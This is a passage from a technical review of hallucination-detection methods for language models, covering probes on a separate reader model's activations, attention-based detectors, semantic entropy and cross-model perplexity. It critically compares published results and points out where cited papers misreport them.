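Pooling the generators makes every detector look better than it is, as the last two rows show. Based on the rates in the table, a detector that scored each response only by the error rate of the model that wrote it would reach an AUROC of 0.72 on the pooled test set. If the score also took the task into account, it would reach about 0.84 on the full corpus, based on Niu and colleagues' counts. The probe isn't given the model or the task, but a response's style and format could reveal much about both.

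Separating the generators removes only part of this advantage, because each generator's responses still mix three tasks. Over the full corpus, GPT-4 wrote something unsupported in 28% of its business descriptions but in only about 4% of its answers to questions. Ranking its responses by task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73, which makes the probe's 0.811 less impressive. Rathmayr and colleagues report averages within generators and averages within tasks, both about 0.86 for the best probe. They don't report an average within each combination of generator and task, which would be more informative.

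A threshold of 0.5 also works less well when errors are rare. The probe learned its probabilities from data where bad responses were common, and its F1 at that threshold drops to about 40% on the two GPT models. Anyone using the probe on a generator that makes fewer errors would need labelled examples from that generator to set a new threshold.

Leaving a generator out of training lowered the probe's performance only slightly, but that test alone is not quite enough, because all six models in RAGTruth responded to the same sources. A probe trained without GPT-4's responses would still have seen five other responses to each source. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore also ran a version that kept the test sources out of training. Leaving out a generator then changed AUROC by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual generators. This is good evidence that the probe does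 not depend on one model's quirks. But all six generators date from 2023 and three belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for a model released three years later.

The probes performed worse on new data than on new generators. The researchers ran the same probes, without retraining, on 30,000 samples from HaluEval, another benchmark of hallucinated text. The four readers scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. The summary scores are more worrying because RAGTruth does contain summaries. Some of what the probes learned about summaries must be specific to RAGTruth's articles, its models or its annotators' rules.

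### Attention to the source

A probe on hidden states gives no reason for its score. Attention weights seem to offer one, since they show how strongly the model draws on each part of the source. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from nothing else. For every attention head and every answer token, they computed

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_answer)

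where A_source is the average weight on a source token and A_answer is the average weight on an answer token written so far. They averaged the ratios over a stretch of text and fitted a logistic regression to the results, one input for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. *LEMON* (2026) still computes the same ratio.

The experiments used the model's own answers, labeled by GPT-4o. An attention-based detector trained on question answering scored 0.853 on summaries, against 0.836 for the best probe on hidden states. When trained on summaries and tested on question answering, the hidden-state probe did better, scoring 0.847 against 0.820. Both detectors did much worse on arbitrary eight-token windows than on passages with boundaries given in advance. On those windows, though, the attention-based detector kept a clear lead when the task changed, scoring about 0.66 against 0.56 to 0.59.

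The ratio depends on length, which matters once a different model does the reading. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on a 300-token source and 40% on the 20 answer tokens so far. The average weight per token is 0.002 for the source and 0.02 for the answer, and the ratio is 0.09. If the source were 600 tokens long and the head still gave it 60%, the ratio would drop to 0.05.

The other property is that the attention used to predict a token comes from the position before it. After "The bridge opened in", a reader has the same attention weights whether the generator went on to write 1931 or 1932. Those weights help produce the next token when a model writes its own text, but when a reader processes someone else's text, they reflect only what came earlier. A wrong word can therefore change the reader's attention only from that word's position onwards.

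A model can also attend to part of a source without using it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to check whether Llama-2-7B had attended to the relevant part of the source when it wrote unsupported passages. The model had done so in 77.5% of cases. They concluded that it usually lost the information after attending to it.

Their detector therefore uses more than attention weights. For each head and each answer token, it takes the 10% of source tokens with the most attention weight, averages their final hidden states, and measures how similar the average is to the answer token's final hidden state. High similarity suggests that the source's content has carried over into the answer. A second score measures how much each feed-forward block changes the model's prediction of the next token. Feed-forward blocks store much of what a model learned in training, so a large change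 suggests that the model is relying on memory. The final score is a weighted sum of the memory scores minus a weighted sum of the source scores, over a few selected layers and heads.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher source scores on supported responses than on unsupported ones, and the later feed-forward blocks had higher memory scores on the unsupported ones. To test for causation, Sun and colleagues scrambled the attention of the heads most associated with copying and amplified the blocks most associated with errors. Each change lowered the model's probability of supported responses more than the same change to other heads or blocks did.

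This account describes how a generator makes errors, but a separate reader hasn't made those errors, so it isn't obvious that the same measurements should work on text the reader didn't write. They most likely work because they also respond to a mismatch between the text and its source. If a detail is made up, the source contains nothing matching it for an attention head to attend to, whoever wrote the text.

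### The same measurements in a separate reader

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, September 2025) tested this by running the model twice, once with the real source and once with a random document in its place, and comparing the predicted next tokens. If swapping the source barely changes the predictions, the answer does not seem to rely on it. The method subtracts the size of this change from an estimate of how much the model draws on memory, based on how late in its layers the model settles on a prediction. It needs no labelled examples.

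The LUMINA paper first tests models on their own responses, then tests six readers on RAGTruth responses from seven generators, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using the generator as its own reader brought no consistent benefit. For example, Llama-2-7B judged Llama-3-8B's responses at least as well as Llama-3-8B did. In a sample of LUMINA's apparent mistakes, GPT-5 attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the misses to incorrect RAGTruth labels. This is only one model's judgment, but it suggests that no detector could score close to 1 on this benchmark.

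A month later, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, trained a classifier on a separate reader's internals. They computed ReDeEP's two scores in Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, while it processed answers to questions about company financial reports. They trained the classifier on Qwen's own answers, then applied it to answers by GPT-4.1-mini. Its F1 was 75.4% on the GPT answers and 74.7% on Qwen's own. Qwen3-0.6b reached an F1 of only 44.8% when prompted for a verdict on the same GPT answers.

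GPT-5, also prompted, reached 76.9%. It caught fewer of the bad answers than the classifier did (66% against 94%), but more of its flags were correct (92% against 63%). LettuceDetect produced the labels and other models checked them, so these figures measure agreement with machine judges. Still, the test covers a generator newer than RAGTruth's and absent from the classifier's training data.

Tan and colleagues' classifier and Obeso and colleagues' probes contradict Rathmayr and colleagues' statement that every existing probe used the generator's own activations. The Grounding Probe paper also describes LUMINA as using the generator's own activations, although Yeh and colleagues had used separate readers as well. The narrower contribution that does seem new is a plain linear probe trained on a separate reader's averaged hidden states to find departures from a source, with controls for unseen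 generators.

The paper also misreports LUMINA's results, which makes its own look weaker by comparison. It gives LUMINA's AUROC on GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses as 0.857, only 0.008 below its own combined detector, and does not claim an improvement. But 0.857 is Yeh and colleagues' result for Llama-2-13B judging its own responses. The Grounding Probe alone scores 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's responses. This comparison still favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled data and LUMINA was not.

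### Eighteen signals

Singh and colleagues published the most elaborate separate reader in May 2026. They measure how much attention every head in every layer gives the source and how widely each head spreads its attention. They also compute three signals across the answer's tokens: the lowest attention any token gives the source, how much that attention varies between tokens, and whether it fades as the answer goes on. Together with the features listed earlier and measures derived from them, these make eighteen kinds of signal. Several have a value for each head or layer, so the classifiers receive between 491 and 2,135 numbers, depending on the reader.

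Three of the eighteen inputs come from outside the reader's internals, including the score from a separate detector, Vectara's HHEM-2.1. The researchers report that the two main attention signals account for over 88% of the total input importance in one of their classifiers. But most of the inputs come from those two signals, and they report no test without the outside detector. So we don't know how well the reader's internals would do alone.

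They also combine the heads into a single score, giving more weight to heads that separated good from bad responses in training. On held-out RAGTruth responses, this score beats a plain average over heads by 0.43 to 0.52 in AUROC. Such a large gain is suspicious. If the combined score does no better than the full system, which reaches at most 0.84, the plain average must be about 0.4 or lower. That is worse than chance, so the average would rank responses backwards, and reversing it would recover much of the gain. More attention to the source, averaged over all heads, would then go with unsupported answers, which is the opposite of what the method's rationale predicts, so only some heads seem to behave as expected.

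The best system for each reader scored between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth, a narrow spread for models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Together with the flat results of the Grounding Probe, this is fairly convincing evidence that a small reader is enough for this benchmark. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's lead over the 8-billion one, which Singh and colleagues emphasize, is at most 0.005, while Rathmayr and colleagues' uncertainty on a similar number of responses is about ±0.013.

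These scores can't be compared directly with those of the Grounding Probe. The proxy system was trained on 10,563 rows, which is 70% of RAGTruth's training split, so its test rows appear to come from that split rather than the official test set. If the researchers divided the data by response, many test sources would also have appeared in training with another model's answer. Their table of results by generator doesn't show whether the method works equally well on GPT-4 and Llama, because they acknowledge that their copy of the data had no generator labels and that the table uses artificial groups of 377 rows.

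### Which ReDeEP?

Both of these papers claim to beat ReDeEP, but Singh and colleagues put its AUROC at 0.733 or 0.746 and Rathmayr and colleagues at 0.824. The original paper explains the difference. Sun and colleagues tested three models, each on its own RAGTruth responses, and scored them either token by token or in longer chunks:

| Model | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, chunks | F1, tokens | F1, chunks |
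|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.699 | 0.719 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.713 | 0.695 |

Rathmayr and colleagues compared their result with the best AUROC, from Llama-2-13B, on the same generator. Singh and colleagues took their AUROC baselines from Llama-2-7B but their F1 baselines, 0.713 and 0.695, from Llama-3-8B. They present their best F1, 0.717, as the first from a separate reader to exceed ReDeEP's token-level score. If they had used Llama-2-7B for F1 as well, their result would have exceeded the token-level score of 0.699 but fallen just short of the chunk-level score of 0.719. It would have been clearly below both scores for Llama-2-13B.

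F1 is a poor basis for this comparison because it depends on how common bad responses are. About half of Llama-2-7B's responses are bad, so a detector that flags every response gets an F1 of about 0.67. In Sun and colleagues' results for that model, perplexity has an F1 of 0.675 even though its AUROC is 0.509, barely better than chance.

The lead in AUROC is more solid, at least for the Grounding Probe. It scores 0.842 on Llama-2-7B's responses and 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's, about 0.09 above ReDeEP both times. But this lead may come from heavier use of labels, so it doesn't show that a separate reader beats the generator's own internals. ReDeEP uses labels only to choose a few layers, heads and weights, while the probe fits hundreds of numbers to thousands of labelled responses. Training the same probe on a generator's own hidden states and on a separate reader's, with the same RAGTruth responses,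 would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

### When the documents get longer

Singh and colleagues also tested their system on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking tasks they had kept out of training. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good answers and on bad ones, so guessing gives 50%. Their seven readers scored between 67.1% and 69.9%. MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, scored 75.0%.

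The researchers attribute the gap to the length of the sources. They had cut training documents to 1,200 characters, while those in the new collection average about 3,000. Depending on the reader, between six and nine of the signals reversed direction, including word overlap and the size of the feed-forward outputs. Values that had pointed to an unsupported answer in training now pointed to a supported one. The score borrowed from the outside detector was one of the few signals that held steady. The explanation is plausible, since length alone can easily shift an attention measure, but the new collection also differs in its tasks and generators. The researchers expect retraining on longer sources and more data to shrink the gap to between one and three points, but they have not yet shown this.

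On RAGTruth the order is reversed. Rathmayr and colleagues ran a MiniCheck model on their test set, and its AUROC was 0.663, more than 0.2 below that of their weakest probe. Each method did well on the kind of data it had trained on. They also trained probes on much larger sets of question-answering examples, up to 428,619, with automatic labels and no source documents. On RAGTruth those probes scored between 0.642 and 0.723, far below the ones trained on 15,090 human-labelled responses with their sources. The two sets of probes differed in other ways too, but after the researchers allowed for the largest of these differences, the probes trained on the smaller, better-matched set still scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher.

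## Can a reader's activations catch false claims when there is no source to check?

Without a source document, a reader can compare an answer only with what it learned in training. Suppose it reads "The bridge opened in 1932". If an article earlier in the text gives 1931, attention can bring the two dates together. Without the article, the hidden state at "1932" can reflect the error only if the forward pass retrieves something about the bridge from the reader's weights. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught more false sentences where they could fill in more blanked-out facts correctly.

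A second problem is that no reader has learned the facts about every minor bridge. If the bridge never appeared in the reader's training text, the true date is as unfamiliar as an invented one. A probe can still beat chance by learning that claims about obscure bridges are often wrong, because language models make more errors about obscure subjects. But such a probe would flag the true date as readily as the false one.

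### Errors that a model repeats

A popular way to catch false answers uses no second model and no internals. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c. If five of ten samples are "Honolulu" and five are "Chicago", the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If all ten are "Chicago", the entropy is 0. The method treats low entropy as a sign that the answer is right.

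Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that break this assumption. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They call an error self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing as the first. To compare meanings, they used a model that tests whether two answers imply each other. They used Llama-3.1-70B to grade the first answer as right or wrong, and a manual review disagreed with its grade on 1 of 300 answers.

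Tan and colleagues tested four generators on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, and no correct answer can have less, so the AUROC on these errors should be at most 0.5. The few higher scores probably arose because the entropy used a fresh draw of ten samples. The generators' own token probabilities did little better, at 0.46 to 0.63. Self-probes did best, at 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, about 0.1 below their 0.86 to 0.96 on the others.

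Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may contribute. Another possibility is that larger models answer more consistently. Some errors that vary in a small model would then become consistent in a larger one, replacing the self-consistent errors that the larger model has learned to avoid.

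Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, propose a mechanism for confident errors of this sort. In their example, a model must say which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but had no association with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. They suggest that training text may link Clapton to Warner Bros. so strongly that the link outweighs the All-Stars condition.

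To test whether frequency has this effect, Tong and colleagues trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how often one fact appeared. The more often it appeared, the more the models' answers leaned towards the person it was about. The effect was large in Ministral-3, smaller in Qwen2.5 and slight in Llama-3.2. This kind of imbalance comes from the training text, so a larger model trained on similar text may well have it too.

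### Adding a second model

Different models often get different questions wrong. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a reader over each question and answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the result with a self-probe:

score = (1 − λ) · s_generator + λ · s_reader

The two s terms are the probes' scores, and both probes are small neural networks. The weight λ runs from 0 (self-probe only) to 1 (reader only), and Tan and colleagues chose it on validation data. The reader was Qwen2.5-14B, except when that model was the generator, in which case they used Llama-3.1-70B. These are the AUROCs on self-consistent errors, with training and test questions from the same dataset:

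| Generator | SciQ, self-probe | SciQ, fused | TriviaQA, self-probe | TriviaQA, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.792 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 | 0.840 | 0.863 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.747 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.933 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.850 |

The average gain is 0.057, twice the gain on inconsistent errors (0.028). When Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, adding the reader helped more, by 0.05 to 0.10.

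Tan and colleagues' choice of errors favours the outside model. A self-consistent error is one the generator repeats when asked again, so selecting these errors removes much of the uncertainty that a self-probe could detect, but not the uncertainty in the outside reader. The disagreement test of Ashuach and colleagues was instead biased against outside probes. Tan and colleagues' result is good evidence that a second model can help catch some errors the generator's own activations miss, but it does not show that outside readers are better in general.

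If the generator is closed, there is no self-probe to combine with the reader's probe, so only the reader's own score matters. Tan and colleagues report that score for one generator, Qwen2.5-7B, on the self-consistent errors in SciQ. The self-probe's AUROC was 0.825.

| Reader | Same family as generator? | Reader alone | Fused | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
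| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

Both large readers beat the self-probe without using the generator's internals. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best λ was 1, so the fused score did not use the generator's hidden states. With Llama-3.1-70B, adding those hidden states improved the result by only 0.005. A much larger reader more than made up for any privileged knowledge the 7B generator had about these answers.

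Tan and colleagues recommend a large reader from a different family. The evidence for size is fairly strong, but the evidence for using a different family is thin. The two 3B readers did equally well alone. The one from the other family helped more only when combined with the self-probe, and the difference was 0.01 on one generator and one dataset.

### Invented names, dates and citations

Trivia answers contain one claim each, but a long answer can mix dozens of true and false ones, so Obeso and colleagues labelled individual entities, such as names, dates and citations. They wrote about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and biography, and had models write long answers to them. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

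Every token in an entity got that entity's label, but often only part of an entity is wrong, as may be the case with the final digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore began with a penalty on every token and gradually shifted to a penalty on the highest-scoring token in each entity. Obeso and colleagues trained plain linear probes and LoRA probes, which include the small trainable adapters mentioned earlier. The table shows how well each method detected hallucinated entities in the model's own long answers, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

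| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC | Llama-3.3-70B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 36% | 0.706 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 27% | 0.714 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 59% | 0.867 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 68% | 0.905 | 72% |

The researchers computed semantic entropy here by cutting the text off just before each entity and sampling ten continuations. Asking the models whether a sentence contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers (AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68), though it worked better on trivia (0.81 to 0.89). Obeso and colleagues consider even their best probe too unreliable for practical use.

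In the cross-model test, LoRA probes on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each scored text from all five models. Most scores on another model's text were within 0.02 to 0.04 of the self-probes' scores.

The grid also shows that probes on larger readers did better, whichever model had written the text. This would make sense if the probes draw on stored facts, since larger models have learned more of them. But larger readers also have larger adapters, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the extra trainable weights may explain part of the advantage.

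The other effect is that every probe did worse on text from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger generator writes correct facts that a smaller reader never learned, and that the reader's probe wrongly flags them as invented. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe on the 70B model, the largest of the five, showed the same pattern. Larger generators' remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Tan and colleagues' counts fit this, since self-consistent errors make up a growing share of all errors as models grow. Both effects make it harder to check a large closed generator with a small open reader.

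Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested whether a smaller reader can still succeed. The task was to find the exact token at which a hallucination starts, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. When SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, answered questions, the best reported result from its own hidden states was 0.38. Gemma 2 2B, reading those answers, reached 0.47. Random scoring would get 0.02, the share of tokens that start a hallucination. Gemma is the stronger model, so they then used SmolLM2 to read answers by Mistral-7B. SmolLM2's best result was 0.24, against 0.22 for Mistral's own hidden states.

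That last comparison is weak evidence. The test set contained only 57 such tokens, the researchers ran the comparison only once, and the two simplest of their five classifiers did better on Mistral's own states. The answers also came from RAGTruth, whose labels depend on the supplied passages, so the smaller reader did not need more knowledge than Mistral.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims and graded the corrections with probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the reader was an earlier version of the generator. The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.

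### Truth or familiarity?

A probe on another model does almost as well as a self-probe, possibly because each reader retrieves the relevant fact and detects a mismatch with the text. In that case, the probes share a signal of factuality. The probes may instead rely on cues that any reader can pick up, such as an obscure name or an exact figure where models tend to invent one. Such cues would transfer between models just as well, but a probe that relied on them would miss confident errors about famous subjects and flag true claims about obscure ones.

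The labels in Obeso and colleagues' study may themselves reward these cues. The researchers told Claude to be sceptical of "highly specific or obscure claims" and to answer "Insufficient Information" when it could not confirm one. They then counted the claims it could not confirm as hallucinated. To check the labels, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. On 50 entities from real answers, a human annotator agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time.

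False alarms at that rate would limit the score of a detector that used only the truth of each claim. Suppose one entity in five is really false, and Claude flags all of these plus 15.8% of the true ones. Then 39% of the entities labelled false are true. A perfect truth detector would correctly rank an entity labelled false against one labelled true in 61% of comparisons and tie in the other 39%, for an AUROC of 0.81. The best probe scored 0.905, so on these assumptions it must partly be predicting which true claims Claude would flag, and obscurity is an obvious cue for that. But the assumptions may be off. If about 39% of the entities were really false, a perfect truth detector would also reach 0.9.

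Cheang and colleagues also tested how well obscurity alone predicts errors, by ranking LLaMA-3-8B's answers by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For errors where the model had little to recall, page views gave an AUROC of 0.87, close to the 0.91 to 0.93 of self-probes. For errors driven by a strong association, page views gave 0.48, about chance, and the best self-probe gave 0.69. The probes therefore capture some information beyond popularity, but they are unreliable where popularity doesn't help. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also interprets such internal signals as familiarity rather than truth.

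Word rarity seems to add little to error prediction. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often phrases from questions and answers occurred in a model's training text. On TriviaQA, adding these counts to the model's token probabilities raised a small neural network's accuracy at predicting errors from 77.6% to 78.1%, well within the margin of error. But token probabilities already depend on how common a phrase is, so familiarity could still play a large role.

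*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives better evidence that probes can detect more than wording. It re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on Llama 2 models' activations for short true and false statements. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that used only the wording was 49% accurate. The two sets of statements share almost no content, so the probes must have found something more general.

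In the same work, however, probes trained only on "larger than" statements did poorly on "smaller than" statements, getting 7% right on the 13B model and 55% on the 70B model. The 7% is far worse than guessing, so the 13B probe had probably learned the order of the numbers instead of whether the statement was true. The 97% score could also reflect familiarity instead of truth, because a correct translation is usually a familiar pair of words.

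Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a simple signal within each dataset but no common one across datasets. They ran true and hallucinated responses from three benchmarks through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each benchmark, most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average hidden states for true and hallucinated responses. This direction alone gave an average AUROC of 0.83, and removing it reduced a probe's performance to chance. Response length could not explain the result, since length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. But the directions from different benchmarks were at right angles to one another, so a direction that works on one benchmark does not help detect hallucinations in another. Lee and colleagues think that different kinds of hallucination may have different directions.

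Training a probe on several datasets at once helps it find what they have in common. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), this raised AUROC on other datasets by 0.23 to 0.42 for three instruction-tuned models, but by at most 0.05 for older GPT-2 models. The wide range of subjects in Obeso and colleagues' training data may explain why their LoRA probes did as well on medical questions they had not trained on. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.88 for both models. Obscure names can't account for that result, but uncertainty might, since semantic entropy reached 0.85 on the 8B model's answers. These were also self-probes, and the cross-model grid covers only long factual text.

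The best sign that knowledge matters for separate readers is Tan and colleagues' comparison of four readers, in which the two large ones scored about 0.06 higher than the small ones. All four processed the same answers, so each had access to any obscure name or odd detail, but larger models may also be better at picking up such cues. A test could use true and false answers about equally well-known subjects. If the large readers rely on knowledge, they should keep most of their lead, while probes that rely on obscurity should fall towards chance.

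## When does a second model's surprise reveal an error?

Training a probe takes labelled answers, often thousands of them, but a reader model's token probabilities give a score without labels. If the reader has learned that the United States entered the Second World War in 1941, it should give a low probability to "1942" when it reads that answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, build two scores on this idea, both computed from one forward pass over the question and the answer.

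### Perplexity and entropy

A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the reader gave it. Perplexity averages the surprise over an answer's tokens and then reverses the logarithm. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is the reader's perplexity on the generator's answer:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here x is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the reader gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0144, and CMP is the cube root of 1/0.0144, or about 4.1. If the last token had a probability of 0.7 instead, CMP would be about 1.26, close to its minimum of 1.

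Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how unsure the reader is at the same positions:

CME = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p(v | x, y_<t) log p(v | x, y_<t)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the second model assigns "1942" a probability of 0.02. If it assigns the other 0.98 to "1941", the entropy is about 0.1. If it assigns 0.02 to each of fifty years, the entropy is log 50, or about 3.9. The surprise at "1942" is the same in both cases, but the model favors a different answer only in the first.

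The entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, CME therefore doesn't depend on which letter was chosen, and measures only the reader's uncertainty about the question.

### Seven models and four tests

Gorbett and Jana used seven open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The generators answered up to 2,000 questions per test on MMLU, TriviaQA with and without a supporting passage, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems that the models solved with written working. Every reader was at least as accurate as the generator it read. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over 14 or 15 model pairs.

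| Test | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, CMP beat the generator's own entropy for 12 of the 15 pairs. On mathematics it led by only 0.04, and neither score was much better than chance. On trivia the generator's entropy beat CMP with and without the passage, although Gorbett and Jana write in their abstract that both cross-model scores outperform the generator's own. The absolute figures matter more than this comparison for someone checking a closed model, because few closed models give full access to their output probabilities.

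CMP is mainly meant to catch confident errors, which leave the generator's entropy low. When Llama-3-8B read OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU, average CMP was 154 times as high where only OLMo was wrong as where both models were right, while OLMo's own entropy hardly differed. But CMP where only OLMo was wrong was only nine times its average over the other three cases (both right, both wrong, only Llama wrong). This implies that CMP in the two cases where Llama was wrong averaged about 25 times its level where both were right. Some of that increase probably comes from false alarms, where OLMo was right and Llama expected something else.

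The spike in the second model's perplexity was 18-fold for one pair of models on trivia and threefold for one pair on mathematics, while the generators' entropy rose by factors of 1.6 and 1.4. Average perplexity exaggerates such contrasts because a few extreme values can dominate it. For example, a one-token answer with a probability of one in a million has a perplexity of a million. The AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the answers, and it was 0.82 for Llama reading OLMo's answers on MMLU.

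CMP did worse than chance for one pair, with an AUROC of 0.42 when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage. The two models' accuracies were one percentage point apart, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that CMP stops working when the reader and the generator have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Their own figures suggest another cause. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even worse, at 0.30, while its entropy scored 0.85. This gap is strange because the generators always wrote their most probable token. That token has a lower probability when a model is unsure, so entropy and perplexity should rise together. OLMo's trivia answers show a similar split. The cause may be technical, such as the format of these models' answers or the eight-token limit, which would cut off a wordy response before it gave the answer. This pair is therefore poor evidence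 for the problem of shared errors, though that problem is real for any reader.

Gorbett and Jana also used CMP to decide which questions to pass on to the stronger model. If a(c) is the accuracy after passing on a fraction c of the questions, and a_w and a_s are the accuracies of the weaker and stronger models, the share of the gap recovered is

PGR(c) = (a(c) − a_w) / (a_s − a_w)

The scores are averaged over all values of c. On MMLU, for pairs more than five points apart, CMP scored 0.80 and the generator's entropy scored 0.55. Random choices would score 0.5, not 0 as the paper states, because passing on a random half of the questions closes half the gap on average. The generator's entropy was therefore almost useless for this purpose, while CMP was good.

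### Does the reader need to be stronger?

Gorbett and Jana compared CMP's AUROC with the capability gap, the reader's accuracy minus the generator's, across pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. On trivia with a passage, the rank correlation was 0.63, so AUROC tended to be higher when the reader had a larger lead. Their results for individual pairs give almost the same correlation, 0.61, for trivia without a passage. The correlations on MMLU (0.12) and mathematics (−0.22) were not statistically significant. They conclude that on multiple-choice questions a reader need not be stronger than the generator, as long as the two come from different families.

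The MMLU results for individual pairs fit the simpler explanation that the reader has to be good at the exam. The two most accurate readers, Qwen-7B (72% correct) and Llama-3-8B (62%), had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.90, whichever generator they read. The three readers that got 42% to 56% of the questions right had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.58. One of these, Llama-1B, was 19 points more accurate than the tiny Gemma model whose answers it read, but this did not help because Llama-1B itself got most questions wrong.

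There is also little sign that using a second model from a different family helps. Llama-3-8B did better on Llama-1B's answers (0.82) than Qwen-7B did (0.79), even though Qwen-7B is more accurate on the exam. The two same-family pairs average 0.83, while the five pairs of similar-sized models from different families that are more than five points apart average 0.78. Two pairs are too few to show that a shared family helps, but they do not suggest that it hurts.

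A reader's accuracy should matter on this test because CMP for a one-letter answer is 1 divided by the probability that the reader gives to that letter. The method therefore comes close to having the reader take the exam and checking whether the two models agree.

### Reading, asking and answering

Gorbett and Jana tested that comparison directly. They had each reader answer the questions itself and flagged the generator's answer if the two differed. They also asked the reader whether the generator's answer was correct, taking the probability of "Yes" as the score, and computed semantic entropy from ten samples of the generator's answers. These are the average AUROCs for pairs more than five points apart:

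| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the reader | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Comparing answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

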